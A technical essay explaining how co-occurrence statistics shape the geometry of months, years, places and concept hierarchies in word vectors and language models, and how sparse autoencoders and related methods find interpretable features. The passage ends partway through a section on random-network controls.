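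The objective also doesn't fully determine the vectors. It depends only on the dot products between target and context vectors, so it stays the same if all the target vectors are stretched in one direction and the context vectors are shrunk to match. Such a stretch preserves exact analogies, because a parallelogram remains a parallelogram, but it can change the order of a word's neighbours. Levy and Goldberg compared two sets of vectors that differed only in this way, and one did much better on tests of meaning. Rotating all the vectors together preserves both analogies and neighbours but changes every coordinate. A single coordinate therefore has no fixed meaning from one run to the next, a problem sparse coding tries to solve.

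## Shapes in language models that word counts predict

Rotating a set of word vectors doesn't change the shape that a group of words forms, so shapes are easier to compare between models than single coordinates. Researchers have found that inside language models the months lie on a circle, historical years lie along a curve, and a linear probe can recover a city's latitude and longitude from its activation.

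Two papers from 2026 derive shapes like these from co-occurrence counts and then look for them in large language models. Karkada and colleagues study times and places. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) studies hierarchies such as organism, animal and bird.

### Why the months form a circle

The derivation for the months assumes that how often two months co-occur, compared with chance, depends only on the interval between them, so March and May have the same value as October and December. Karkada and colleagues checked this on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and found that it holds well, with co-occurrence falling roughly exponentially as the interval grows.

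In the normalised table of co-occurrences, each month's row is then the previous month's row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are waves that rise and fall a whole number of times over the year. To see why, let C(Δ) be the value for two months that are Δ apart, and give month m the score cos(2πkm/12), a wave with k cycles a year. Multiplying the table by these scores gives:

Σ C(Δ) cos(2πk(m + Δ)/12) = λ_k cos(2πkm/12), where λ_k = Σ C(Δ) cos(2πkΔ/12)

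Both sums run over all twelve intervals. The sine terms cancel because an interval counts the same forwards and backwards. The result is the original wave multiplied by λ_k, so the wave is an eigenvector. A sine wave with the same number of cycles has the same eigenvalue, so nearly all the waves come in pairs.

The four seasons make a smaller example. Suppose the table contains these values:

| | spring | summer | autumn | winter |
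|---|---|---|---|---|
| spring | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| summer | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| autumn | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| winter | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has the largest eigenvalue, 1.9, but it doesn't distinguish the seasons. The patterns (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) come next, both with 0.9. If we use these two as coordinates, spring is at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order. The last pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1), has an eigenvalue of 0.3. As a third coordinate, it raises spring and autumn and lowers summer and winter, which bends the circle into a saddle. The month vectors have the same saddle shape in three dimensions, and the paper calls them "Calendar Pringles".

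When co-occurrence decays exponentially, slow waves are always stronger than fast ones. The size of the wave with n cycles a year is proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²n²), where σ is the interval, in half-years, over which co-occurrence falls to about 37% of its value. If that interval were three months (σ = 0.5), the wave with two cycles would be 56% as large as the wave with one, and the wave with three cycles 39% as large. A plot of the two strongest patterns therefore shows a plain circle, and adding more dimensions reveals ripples.

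The theory fits real word vectors well, though not exactly. "May" is also a verb, which pulls its vector off the circle, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they calculated the axes. The theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes. In a harder test, the team joined dates such as "January 1" into single words, and the vectors for all 365 dates followed the predicted curves.

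### Years and places

Historical years lie on a line from 1700 to 2020 and don't wrap around. The eigenvectors are still waves, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles, and the years form an open curve instead of a loop. The word vectors match this prediction except for kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that their co-occurrences depend on more than the interval between them. The kinks support the explanation because they appear where the co-occurrence counts also depart from the expected pattern.

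The waves also explain why a linear probe can read a year from a vector. No single wave increases steadily with time, but a weighted sum of several can approximate a straight line, and adding more waves improves the approximation. According to the theory, the squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/r for years and 1/√r for places on a map, where r is the number of dimensions the probe uses. Vectors for the years 1900 to 2020 followed the predicted rate. A successful probe for dates is therefore weak evidence that a model has one direction for time.

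For places, the team used the 48 contiguous US states and assumed that the co-occurrence of two states depends only on the distance between their centres. The states are unevenly spaced, so the eigenvectors have no neat formula, but a computer can still find them. The strongest eigenvectors change gradually across the map, and similar patterns appear in word vectors, a text embedding model and a large language model. This comparison is looser than the one for months, because the team chose the two constants in the formula relating co-occurrence to distance by eye and compared the maps mainly by their appearance.

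### The match with a language model

The language model was Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google with about two billion parameters. Karkada and colleagues gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the activation at the last token. The months formed a circle and the years a curve, much as they did in the word vectors, so the shapes probably come from the training text in both cases.

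Some of Gemma's geometry comes from how it splits text into tokens rather than from word counts. The model reads years one digit at a time, and years with the same final digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, have similar activations. For the states, the strongest pattern mostly separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest, and the team left it out of the comparison. A later model that splits text differently might well have the same map without these patterns.

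A language model's representation of a word can also change with context, unlike a fixed word vector. When the prompt was only the name of a month, "May" stayed out of place in every layer. In the full sentence, it moved towards its proper place on the circle over successive layers.

### Why the circle survives without the months' own counts

If the circle comes from how often months co-occur with each other, removing those counts should destroy it. The paper's abstract describes removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but the team actually edited the co-occurrence table, setting every cell for a pair of months to the value expected by chance. Deleting whole sentences would also have removed some of the months' co-occurrences with other words.

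The edit changed 144 of the table's 625 million cells. With "May" again left out, the months still formed a circle in the right order in 1,000-dimensional vectors calculated from the edited table. Their dot products came close to the values that the team had removed.

This is because many other words also vary with the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" does the opposite, so each month's place in the year can still be worked out from the counts for these words. Suppose 1,200 seasonal words, including the months, are spread evenly over the year. A month's score on the yearly wave is a weighted sum over all 1,200 words. Removing the twelve months from the sum shrinks the score by about 1% and leaves the order the same.

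The number of dimensions also matters. If the vectors had as many dimensions as there are words, they could reproduce the edited cells exactly, and the circle would disappear. With only 1,000 dimensions, the vectors keep just the strongest patterns in the table, and a pattern shared by hundreds of words is much stronger than an edit to twelve of them. For the same reason, analogies survive the removal of text that pairs "king" with "queen".

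Karkada and colleagues tested the explanation with a table of only the months and ten seasonal words, with the cells for pairs of months still blanked out. The months again formed a circle. When the team replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order. The seasonal words made the test easier, since the team had picked words whose vectors were strongly related to those of the months. Randomly chosen words also helped, but more slowly.

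A later model should therefore still arrange the months in a circle even if they appear together more or less often in its training text, as long as the use of many words varies with the season.

### Broad branches first, finer ones later

Hierarchies need a different notion of distance. Nava and Wyart take theirs from WordNet, a database that links English words by "is a" relations. A bird is an animal and an animal is an organism, so "bird" is one link from "animal" and two from "organism". In Wikipedia, words with fewer links between them co-occur more often on average. The normalised co-occurrence of two words d links apart is roughly:

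f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

This gives 0.57 for one link, 0.17 for two, 0.05 for three and 0.01 for four. Individual pairs vary around these averages.

In the paper's main example, "organism" branches into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Suppose we give the three plant words positive scores and the three animal words matching negative ones. "Organism" is equally far from both branches, so their contributions to its score cancel and it stays at zero. "Flower" is closer to the other plant words than to the animal words, so its score stays positive. With the right balance between the middle and bottom levels, the whole pattern comes back multiplied by a single number, so it is an eigenvector. Putting the fitted formula into a table for these seven words gives the following as the four strongest patterns:

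| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All seven words have the same sign | 3.47 |
| Plants against animals | 2.71 |
| Flower against tree | 1.80 |
| Bird against fish | 1.80 |

Broad splits come first because more words contribute to them. Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for any regular tree in which co-occurrence depends only on distance. An embedding with too few dimensions would separate plants from animals but not birds from fish.

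Because the last two eigenvalues are equal, a little noise in the counts can mix their patterns. A direction that separates only birds from fish might therefore appear in one set of vectors and not in another. The plane that contains both splits would be much more stable.

Nava and Wyart found the predicted order for the organism tree in word2vec-type vectors and in Gemma 2B, an earlier model than the one used for the months. For Gemma, they used the unembedding vectors, the stored vectors with which the model scores vocabulary entries.

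They then sampled up to 5,000 trees of fifteen words under each of 21 root words. For each tree, they compared the space spanned by the k strongest predicted patterns with the space spanned by the k strongest patterns in the actual vectors. An overlap of 1 means that the spaces are identical, and random vectors would give k/15 on average. The paper plots the results as curves and doesn't give a single figure for the fit. For both word2vec and Gemma, the overlap was clearly higher than when they shuffled which vector belonged to which word. It was also higher than in a stricter test, where they shuffled the vectors only within each tree. Using smaller trees of seven words, they could test 144 root words, and for most of these the overlap was again higher than in the stricter test.

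These trees are tidier than the language as a whole. Every word in them has either two branches below it or none, and the researchers kept only words that they could assign a single sense.

### The functional explanation

An earlier paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), explains hierarchical geometry by how the vectors affect the model's output. It starts from the requirement that a vector for "animal" should make the output more likely to be about an animal, without changing which animal is most likely.

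The geometry follows from how a model scores tokens. Adding a vector v to the final activation changes a token's score by the dot product of v with the token's unembedding vector g. The log-odds of "dog" against "cat" therefore change by:

v · (g_dog − g_cat)

If v represents only "animal", this must be zero, so "dog", "cat" and every other animal word must have the same dot product with v. Making the output more about animals also shouldn't favour birds over other animals, so on this account the difference between the "bird" and "animal" vectors must be perpendicular to the "animal" vector.

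Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet in Gemma 2B, after rescaling the unembedding vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. They used 70% of the words in each category to estimate its vector. The held-out words lined up with the vector about as predicted, and random words did not. Results for the larger model LLaMA-3-8B were similar. They also calculated how adding a vector would change the log-odds between pairs of words:

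| Vector added | Average change for that contrast | Average change for a finer contrast |
|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 | −0.06 (mammal to reptile) |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 | 0.38 (crystal to food) |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 | −0.15 (athlete to player) |

The averages for the finer contrasts are close to zero, but their standard deviations are between 1.1 and 1.6, so the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile can still shift noticeably. The numbers are dot products between vectors at the very end of the model, so they don't show how the text would change if someone edited an earlier layer.

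*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the vectors are perpendicular for a trivial reason. Random vectors in a space with 2,048 dimensions, as in Gemma 2B, are nearly perpendicular anyway, and the rescaling pushes them further apart. Suppose the vectors a, b and c for three unrelated words have length 1 and are exactly perpendicular. We can call the words a category and represent it by their average, (a + b + c)/3. The average's dot product with a is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself. The difference between a and the average is therefore perpendicular to the average, even though the category is meaningless. The post reports much the same geometry for nonsense categories and for random, untrained unembedding vectors.

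Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described new ones. When the team paired each category with a random parent, the vectors were no longer perpendicular, so high dimension can't be the whole explanation. Shuffling the words did leave them perpendicular, as the post's argument implies, because each child category was still a subset of its parent. The team then estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so that a child's words were no longer all included in its parent's. The real vectors stayed nearly perpendicular, but the shuffled ones did not. This is a good answer to the post's objection about perpendicularity. Its other objection, that even random categories form neat triangles and pyramids, is harder to dismiss, so these shapes are poor evidence on their own.

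### Where the two explanations differ

Nava and Wyart applied the same test for perpendicular vectors to embeddings they calculated from f(d) alone. The differences between child and parent vectors were again nearly perpendicular to the parent vectors. These embeddings don't come from a language model, so the pattern can't by itself show that a model arranges concepts this way to control them separately.

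The explanation from word counts predicts that simple word vectors should have the same hierarchy and that broad splits should be stronger than fine ones. The functional explanation predicts neither. Both predictions held in the tests on word2vec and Gemma. The count explanation also implies that the vectors will be only roughly perpendicular, even without noise, whereas the functional explanation implies that ideal vectors are exactly perpendicular.

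The functional account is more specific about control, predicting that adding the "animal" vector will not change the odds between "dog" and "cat". The co-occurrence theory doesn't guarantee this, although it would be roughly true if the vectors were roughly perpendicular.

The accounts are compatible, since Park and colleagues ask what linear representations must look like if they exist and don't try to explain why they exist. Counts could produce the geometry during training, and the model could then use it. The best test of whether counts are the cause would be to change them in the training text and train a new language model. Neither of the two 2026 papers does this, because the edit to the month counts applied only to word vectors. The closest experiment is Jerpelea's, in which a transformer learned a ring of hidden states only when its training text contained one.

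### Beyond one vector per word

The main Gemma test of hierarchies used unembedding vectors. Like word vectors, these are fixed for each vocabulary entry, so the test provides little evidence about concepts that depend on context. Nava and Wyart therefore also tried activations from the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using a single word such as "Animal" as the prompt. The overlap with the predicted patterns was still above chance but "much weaker".

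The middle layers may still contain the hierarchy even though the overlap is weaker there. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for it in the middle layers of four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used names that often have several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", and for each model kept only the facts it answered correctly. For each level of a hierarchy, they fitted a linear map between the activation for a name and the activation for its category. They then tested the maps on separate branches, for example fitting the maps for places on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing them on Asia and Africa.

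In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps identified the right category for 93% of organisations, 89% of people, 72% of organisms, 68% of places and 52% of research topics. The researchers also edited the activations, for instance by subtracting "part of France" from "Paris" and adding "part of Germany". The new category became more probable than the old one in 35% to 67% of cases, depending on the subject. In one failure, the model still predicted that LeBron James was a basketball player after an edit towards "tennis player".

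The two results probably differ largely because the methods differ. Nava and Wyart asked whether the hierarchy accounts for the strongest patterns among the activations. Sakata and colleagues searched for the directions that best predict a known category, and found them in about 150 to 250 of the several thousand dimensions. The rest of the space can hold stronger patterns unrelated to the hierarchy. Sakata and colleagues' maps also don't always match the tree. One correctly placed "dolphin" among the cetaceans, but the map for the next level up put it with the fish. Because they didn't compare their results with word counts, we can't tell from the study whether co-occurrence explains the geometry in these layers.

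Some geometry depends on the prompt in ways that word counts from the training text can't capture. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports that language models look up facts by the order in which the prompt mentions them. A fact can come first in one prompt and third in another, but a table of word counts has the same values for both. The belief states that Shai and colleagues found in transformers also depend on the whole sequence so far.

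Karkada and colleagues discuss a borderline case, a grid that exists only in the prompt. When the prompt consists of a random walk on this grid, a language model's activations take on the grid's shape. The shape is accurate in the middle and distorted at the edges, as their theory would predict for a grid. They suggest that the model may calculate something like co-occurrence counts from the prompt itself. If so, pair counts would still explain the shape, but researchers would have to count pairs in the prompt as well as in the training text.

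## Sparse autoencoders and how they differ from the earlier methods

Researchers picked the groups in the last section, such as months, years and animals, before they looked inside a model. Class induction means finding groups without such a list. Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) try to do this for vectors. Both write each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large shared dictionary. Each direction then defines a category, and a vector can belong to several at once.

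### Atoms of discourse

The vector for "tie" mixes its uses for a piece of clothing, a drawn match and a physical act. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argue that this vector should be close to a weighted average of the vectors that the separate uses would have if they were different words, with each use weighted by its share of the word's occurrences. To test this, they merged random pairs of words in Wikipedia, turning each pair into one invented word with two meanings. With 1,000 pairs, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors averaged 0.91, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

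This doesn't yet reveal the uses of "tie", because infinitely many sets of vectors have the same weighted average. Arora and colleagues therefore looked for parts that many words share. If one part of "tie" means clothing, it should also be a part of "blouse" and "trousers". Sparse coding searches for directions A_j, which they call atoms of discourse, and weights α_wj that minimise the total error:

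Σ_w ‖v_w − Σ_j α_wj A_j‖²

Here v_w is the vector for word w, and at most five of its weights can be nonzero. The algorithm alternates between choosing the best atoms for each word and adjusting the atoms to fit the words that use them. If each word could use only one atom, this would be ordinary clustering.

With 300-dimensional vectors, about 2,000 atoms worked best. These are the five atoms for "tie" and for "spring", each shown by its three nearest words:

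| tie | spring |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | beginning, until, months |
| season, teams, winning | dampers, brakes, suspension |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | flower, flowers, flowering |
| wires, cables, wiring | creek, brook, river |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo | humid, winters, summers |

The opera atom for "tie" looks like a mistake, and Arora and colleagues report that the last one or two atoms listed for a word are often wrong. For "spring", the atoms for time, flowers and climate all fit the season, while none fits the verb. The 2,000 atoms can't match dictionary senses one to one, because English has far more word senses than that. The team also threw out about 100 atoms that appeared for many words but had no apparent meaning.

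In another test, the program received an ambiguous word and 20 short word lists, some of which described real senses of that word. When it picked four lists, 65% of its picks were right and it found 75% of the real senses, which is about as well as non-native English speakers did. The program used the word's own vector as well as the atoms, so the atoms alone don't explain the result.

Arora and colleagues note that the atoms resemble both Brown clusters and the topics of a topic model. A word belongs to only one Brown cluster but can have several atoms. However, "spring" has the same five atoms in every sentence, because the method starts from one vector per word type.

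### From word vectors to activations

Sparse word vectors existed before 2016. Murphy and colleagues built sparse, non-negative vectors from a table of PMI values in 2012, and Faruqui and colleagues converted ordinary word vectors into sparse ones in 2015. In *xSense* (2018), Chang, Chi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on word2vec vectors and pointed out that its dictionary plays the same role as the atoms of discourse.

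In 2021 Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning, the general name for this kind of search, to a transformer's activations. The method could then classify each occurrence of a word (a token) instead of the word in general (a type), so "spring" can have different features in a sentence about gardens and in one about mattresses.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature values, most of them zero, and the decoder uses those values to rebuild the activation. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used at Anthropic, the formulas are:

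f(x) = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of the matrix W_e detects one feature, and the matching column of W_d is that feature's direction. The vectors b_e and b_d are constants that the SAE learns along with the matrices. Training minimises the following loss over billions of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is proportional to the total feature activity, and λ sets its weight. The columns of W_d are held at length 1 because otherwise training could make the penalty negligible by shrinking the feature values and lengthening the directions to compensate.

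For example, suppose activations have only two dimensions, the constant b_d is zero, and the dictionary has three features: season at (1, 0), coil at (0, 1) and stream at (−0.6, −0.8). A token of "spring" has the activation (2, 0.3), and λ is 1. Setting season to 2 and coil to 0.3 rebuilds the activation exactly, but the penalty is 2.3. Setting season to 1.5 and the other features to zero gives an error of 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.34 and a penalty of 1.5, for a total of 1.84, the lowest possible with this dictionary. The penalty removes the weak coil feature, as intended, but it also shrinks the season feature from 2 to 1.5.

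Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the TopK version, which sets the number of active features directly:

f(x) = TopK(W_e (x − b_d))

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no penalty. With k = 1, the season feature in the example keeps its full value of 2 and the error falls to 0.09. But every token then gets the same number of features, whether its context is simple or complicated. A third version, JumpReLU, learns a threshold for each feature and leaves any value above it unchanged.

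Sparse coding, as Arora and colleagues used it, searches for the best weights separately for each vector. An SAE's encoder calculates them in a single step, which makes it practical to process billions of activations. Bricken and colleagues also preferred the encoder because a more powerful search might recover features that are present in the activations but that the language model can't detect. An encoder is about as simple as a layer of the model, so the model can probably detect whatever the encoder can.

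### The one-layer study and larger models

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, which was tiny even for 2023. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion of its activations, and examined one with 4,096 most closely.

One of these features responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The share is 98% where the feature is strongly active and only 25% where it is barely active, so someone who looked only at the top examples would overestimate how specific the feature is to Arabic script. The feature also misses some Arabic tokens, such as the prefix "al-", which another feature covers. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. They found no single neuron equivalent to this feature.

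To see whether this was typical, a member of the team scored a total of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. A score above 8 meant that an explanation fitted well, and the median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The sample was small, but features also did better in an automated test. Claude wrote an explanation for each feature or neuron, then used the explanation to guess which tokens that feature or neuron made more likely. Its guesses were right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance.

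The features left part of the model unexplained. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the neurons normally provide. The largest dictionary raised this to 94.5%. Larger dictionaries also contained narrower features. One had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. Brown clustering puts every occurrence of "the" in one class, and a hidden Markov model would probably put nearly all of them in one state.

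Researchers have since scaled the method up considerably. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. More recent releases have fewer features per SAE but cover every layer. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for all layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) does the same for seven Qwen models, with roughly 32,000 to 128,000 features per layer, 50 or 100 of them active on each token. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a larger open-weight model.

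Cost is therefore no longer the main obstacle. Yet Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team behind the release has given lower priority to fundamental research on tools like SAEs. Such doubts arise partly because it isn't obvious what an SAE feature is.

### A sparse autoencoder as a topic model

Girrbach and Akata argue that a feature is a topic. They start from a version of latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) that generates vectors instead of words. Each document still has topic proportions θ, but every topic has a direction. The document's embedding, D, is the sum of many small contributions plus some noise. Each contribution lies along one topic's direction and has a random strength.

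If s is the total strength of the contributions and the columns of W are the topic directions, the embedding is roughly:

D = s W θ + noise

An SAE works in the opposite direction, from the embedding to the topics. Let a = sθ be the list of topic strengths. The most probable s and θ are those with the smallest negative log-probability, which has three parts:

- The noise has a normal distribution with variance σ², so a reconstruction error costs ‖D − Wa‖² / 2σ².
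- The total strength has an exponential distribution with rate β, so it costs βs. The proportions add up to one, so s is just the sum of the a_k.
- All topic proportions are equally probable, so θ adds only a constant.

The total to minimise is therefore:

‖D − Wa‖² / 2σ² + β Σ a_k

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the SAE loss with λ = 2σ²β. On this reading, the L1 penalty follows from the assumption that large total strengths are improbable, and it should be heavier when the embeddings are noisier.

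The derivation depends on three assumptions. Girrbach and Akata have whole documents in mind, and all three are more doubtful for the activations of single tokens, or at least no safer:

- Many small contributions make up each vector. This is plausible for a document, to which hundreds of words may each add a little. The activation for one token could easily have a few large parts, such as the identity of the current word.
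- Each topic has a single fixed direction. The months form a circle inside language models, and no single direction can represent a position on a circle.
- The strengths of different topics are independent once the proportions are fixed. Since all proportions are equally probable, the model can't express that a text about birds is usually also about animals. Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that their derivation doesn't cover SAEs designed for such hierarchies.

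For TopK SAEs, they replace the first assumption with a fixed number of active topics and keep the other two.

The argument also has a gap, because it requires conflicting values of κ, a quantity that grows with the number of contributions. κ has to be large for the mixture in an embedding to match the document's proportions, but the loss takes the exact L1 form only if κ is 1. With κ = 1, if a document's proportions are half one topic and half another, the actual shares in an embedding would vary around one half with a standard deviation of 0.35. So the derivation explains why SAEs should behave like topic models, but it doesn't prove that they are the same thing.

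### How good the topics are

Girrbach and Akata also built a working topic model. They trained SAEs with 3,072 features on document embeddings, estimated which words go with each feature, and merged the features into 50 to 500 topics. They compared the result with eight neural topic models on newsgroup posts, film reviews, restaurant reviews, news stories and tweets. A language model, Phi-4, acted as the judge. It looked for the intruder among six words, where guessing would succeed 17% of the time, and rated each topic's coherence from 0 to 100:

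| Topics | Intruder found, SAE | Intruder found, best other model | Rating, SAE | Rating, best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54.3% | 44.6% | 77.3 | 70.2 |
| 100 | 51.5% | 38.5% | 78.0 | 69.0 |
| 200 | 46.6% | 37.6% | 75.7 | 68.2 |
| 500 | 40.5% | 31.8% | 71.2 | 59.6 |

The SAE topics won every comparison in the table and were the second most varied. But the eight rival models did not include ordinary LDA, which people often judge at least as good as newer models, according to Hoyle and colleagues. The merging step may also have helped the SAE topics, because it grouped features whose words had similar word vectors. This tends to produce lists of related words regardless of how good the features are.

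The topics were more coherent as word lists than they were relevant to the documents. Phi-4 rated only 38% of the topics that the SAE model had marked as active in a document as relevant to it, compared with 29% for the best competing model.

### Themes and levers

Girrbach and Akata infer that SAE features are themes that together describe an embedding, not levers for controlling a model. If they are right, a researcher could use features to find out what a model represents but shouldn't expect to change its behaviour with them.

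Researchers who want to steer a model with a feature usually set its value to some number v and leave everything else alone. If d_i is the feature's direction, the new activation is:

x′ = x + (v − f_i(x)) d_i

The model then continues from x′. In 2025 Wu and colleagues published AxBench, a test in which a language model rates steered text from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the instruction and including the intended concept. Steering with SAEs scored below 0.2 overall, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored above 1.

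Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, reply that the test used the wrong features. Some features mainly detect a pattern in the input, and others mainly affect the output. One feature that was active on the word "primary" had no useful effect when they turned it up, and at high values the model just repeated "school". A feature for hair produced coherent sentences that mentioned hair. To find features of the second kind, they turned up each feature once on a neutral prompt and measured how much more likely its associated words became. They then steered Gemma 2 9B using only features that passed this check. The table also includes LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights for each concept:

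| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE, features that passed the check | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| SAE, all features, as run by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |

The selected features scored about three times as high as the SAEs in AxBench. Some of that gain must come from other differences in the set-up, because Arad and colleagues also got better scores without the check. The check raised the score by 86% at layer 20 but only 21% at layer 31. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), a similar selection raised the steering score for a small Qwen model from 0.171 to 0.399.

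Better labels help too. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features with the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". For several forums, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA, though less well than prompting. The features worked nearly as well when they were chosen without checking their effect on the output. So for these features, a good description of when one is active was also a fairly good guide to what it does.

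Features that are strongly correlated with a model's answers can have little effect on them. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) picked the features with the strongest statistical link to a model's answers. Steering with them changed the probability of the answer by a median of 0.02% to 0.09%.

The topic-model derivation can't settle the dispute, because it concerns a loss that doesn't include the language model's output. Minimising that loss doesn't determine whether changing a feature will change the output. The Arabic script feature, for example, described the input well and was also a cause of the model's predictions.

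### The five methods compared

No published study seems to compare Brown clusters or hidden Markov states numerically with SAE features from a language model. *Sparse Coding of Neural Word Embeddings for Multilingual Sequence Labeling* (Berend, 2016) makes the closest comparison, using sparse features from word vectors. Berend built 1,024 Brown clusters and 1,024 sparse features from the same Wikipedia articles and used each set to predict parts of speech in 12 languages. Average accuracy was 93.3% with the Brown clusters. With sparse features from four kinds of word vector, it was 94.4%, 93.7%, 93.6% and 91.9%. The choice of vectors mattered more than the choice between clusters and features. As with the earlier comparisons, similar accuracy doesn't show that the categories are the same.

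SAEs use context more flexibly than the older methods, but most language models process text from left to right, so the activations for a token can't depend on later words. Jørgensen and Hansen give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activations at "bar" are identical in both sentences, so no SAE can distinguish the two meanings at that token. A hidden Markov model could in principle use the later words, and LDA uses the whole document.

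The table lists the five methods. Word vectors alone have no categories, so their row uses the atoms of discourse. The entry for "spring" in that row is a result from Arora and colleagues. The other entries for "spring" illustrate what each method allows.

| Method | What it classifies | Categories per item | What counts as context | What it optimises | Usual number of categories | The word "spring" |
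|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown clustering | Word types | One | The adjacent words | Mutual information between adjacent classes | 800 or 1,000 | One class for the season, the coil, the stream and the verb |
| Hidden Markov model | Word tokens | One state per token | The rest of the sentence, through neighbouring states | Probability of the text | About 45 to 50 for parts of speech | A noun state in "a cold spring", a verb state in "they spring up" |
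| LDA | Word tokens and documents | One topic per token, several per document | All words in the document, in any order | Probability of the documents | About 20 to 200 | A gardening topic in one article, a car topic in another |
| Word vectors with atoms | Word types | Up to five | Words within a few places, over the whole collection | Reconstruction error of the word vectors | About 2,000 | Time, car suspension, flowers, streams and climate, all at once in every sentence |
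| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, usually one per token | Often 50 to 100 | The token and whatever the model has kept from earlier text | Reconstruction error and sparsity | Tens of thousands to millions | Season features after "the flowers of", coil features after "the mattress had a broken" |

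## How much of a feature is the word and how much is the context

An SAE can use different features for "spring" in different sentences, but it may not do so often. A dictionary with 32,000 features has room for one feature per common word. Those features would be easy to label, but you could write the same labels from a vocabulary list without looking inside the model.

Training encourages features that represent only the word, because leaving out the context can add little error. Suppose the token "the" in a mathematics paper has the activation (10, 2), where the first coordinate depends on the word and the second on the subject of the text. Rebuilding it as (10, 0) leaves a squared error of 4 out of a squared length of 104. A dictionary that contains only words would therefore recover 96% of the squared length without representing the subject at all.

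Real activations also depend heavily on the word. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, compared activations from full prompts with the activation that each vocabulary entry produces on its own. In every model and layer they tried, the closest match was the prompt's own last token more than 20% of the time. Gemma 2B has a vocabulary of 256,000, so the rate by chance would be close to zero. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in a public SAE for GPT-2 Small mainly reconstruct common single tokens. Some short phrases occur millions of times more often than others, and an SAE lowers its average error most by reconstructing the common ones accurately.

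Their remedy is to give each token type w its own vector, T(w), and add it to the reconstruction:

x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d + T(w)

The features then only have to describe how this occurrence of the word differs from the word in general. With the extra table, SAEs needed about 25% fewer active features to rebuild GPT-2's activations equally well, and fewer than 5% of the features were active on any token shown alone. In a blind comparison, the average complexity of TopK features rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). The comparison covered only 20 features per SAE, but it suggests that the activations contained contextual patterns that the ordinary SAE mostly missed, learning features for words instead.

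### Interpretable features in random networks

A stricter control is to train SAEs on a language model with random weights. Such a model has learned nothing about language, so any interpretable features must come from the text, the architecture or the SAE itself. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

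- the ordinary trained model
- the model at the start of training, before it had seen any text
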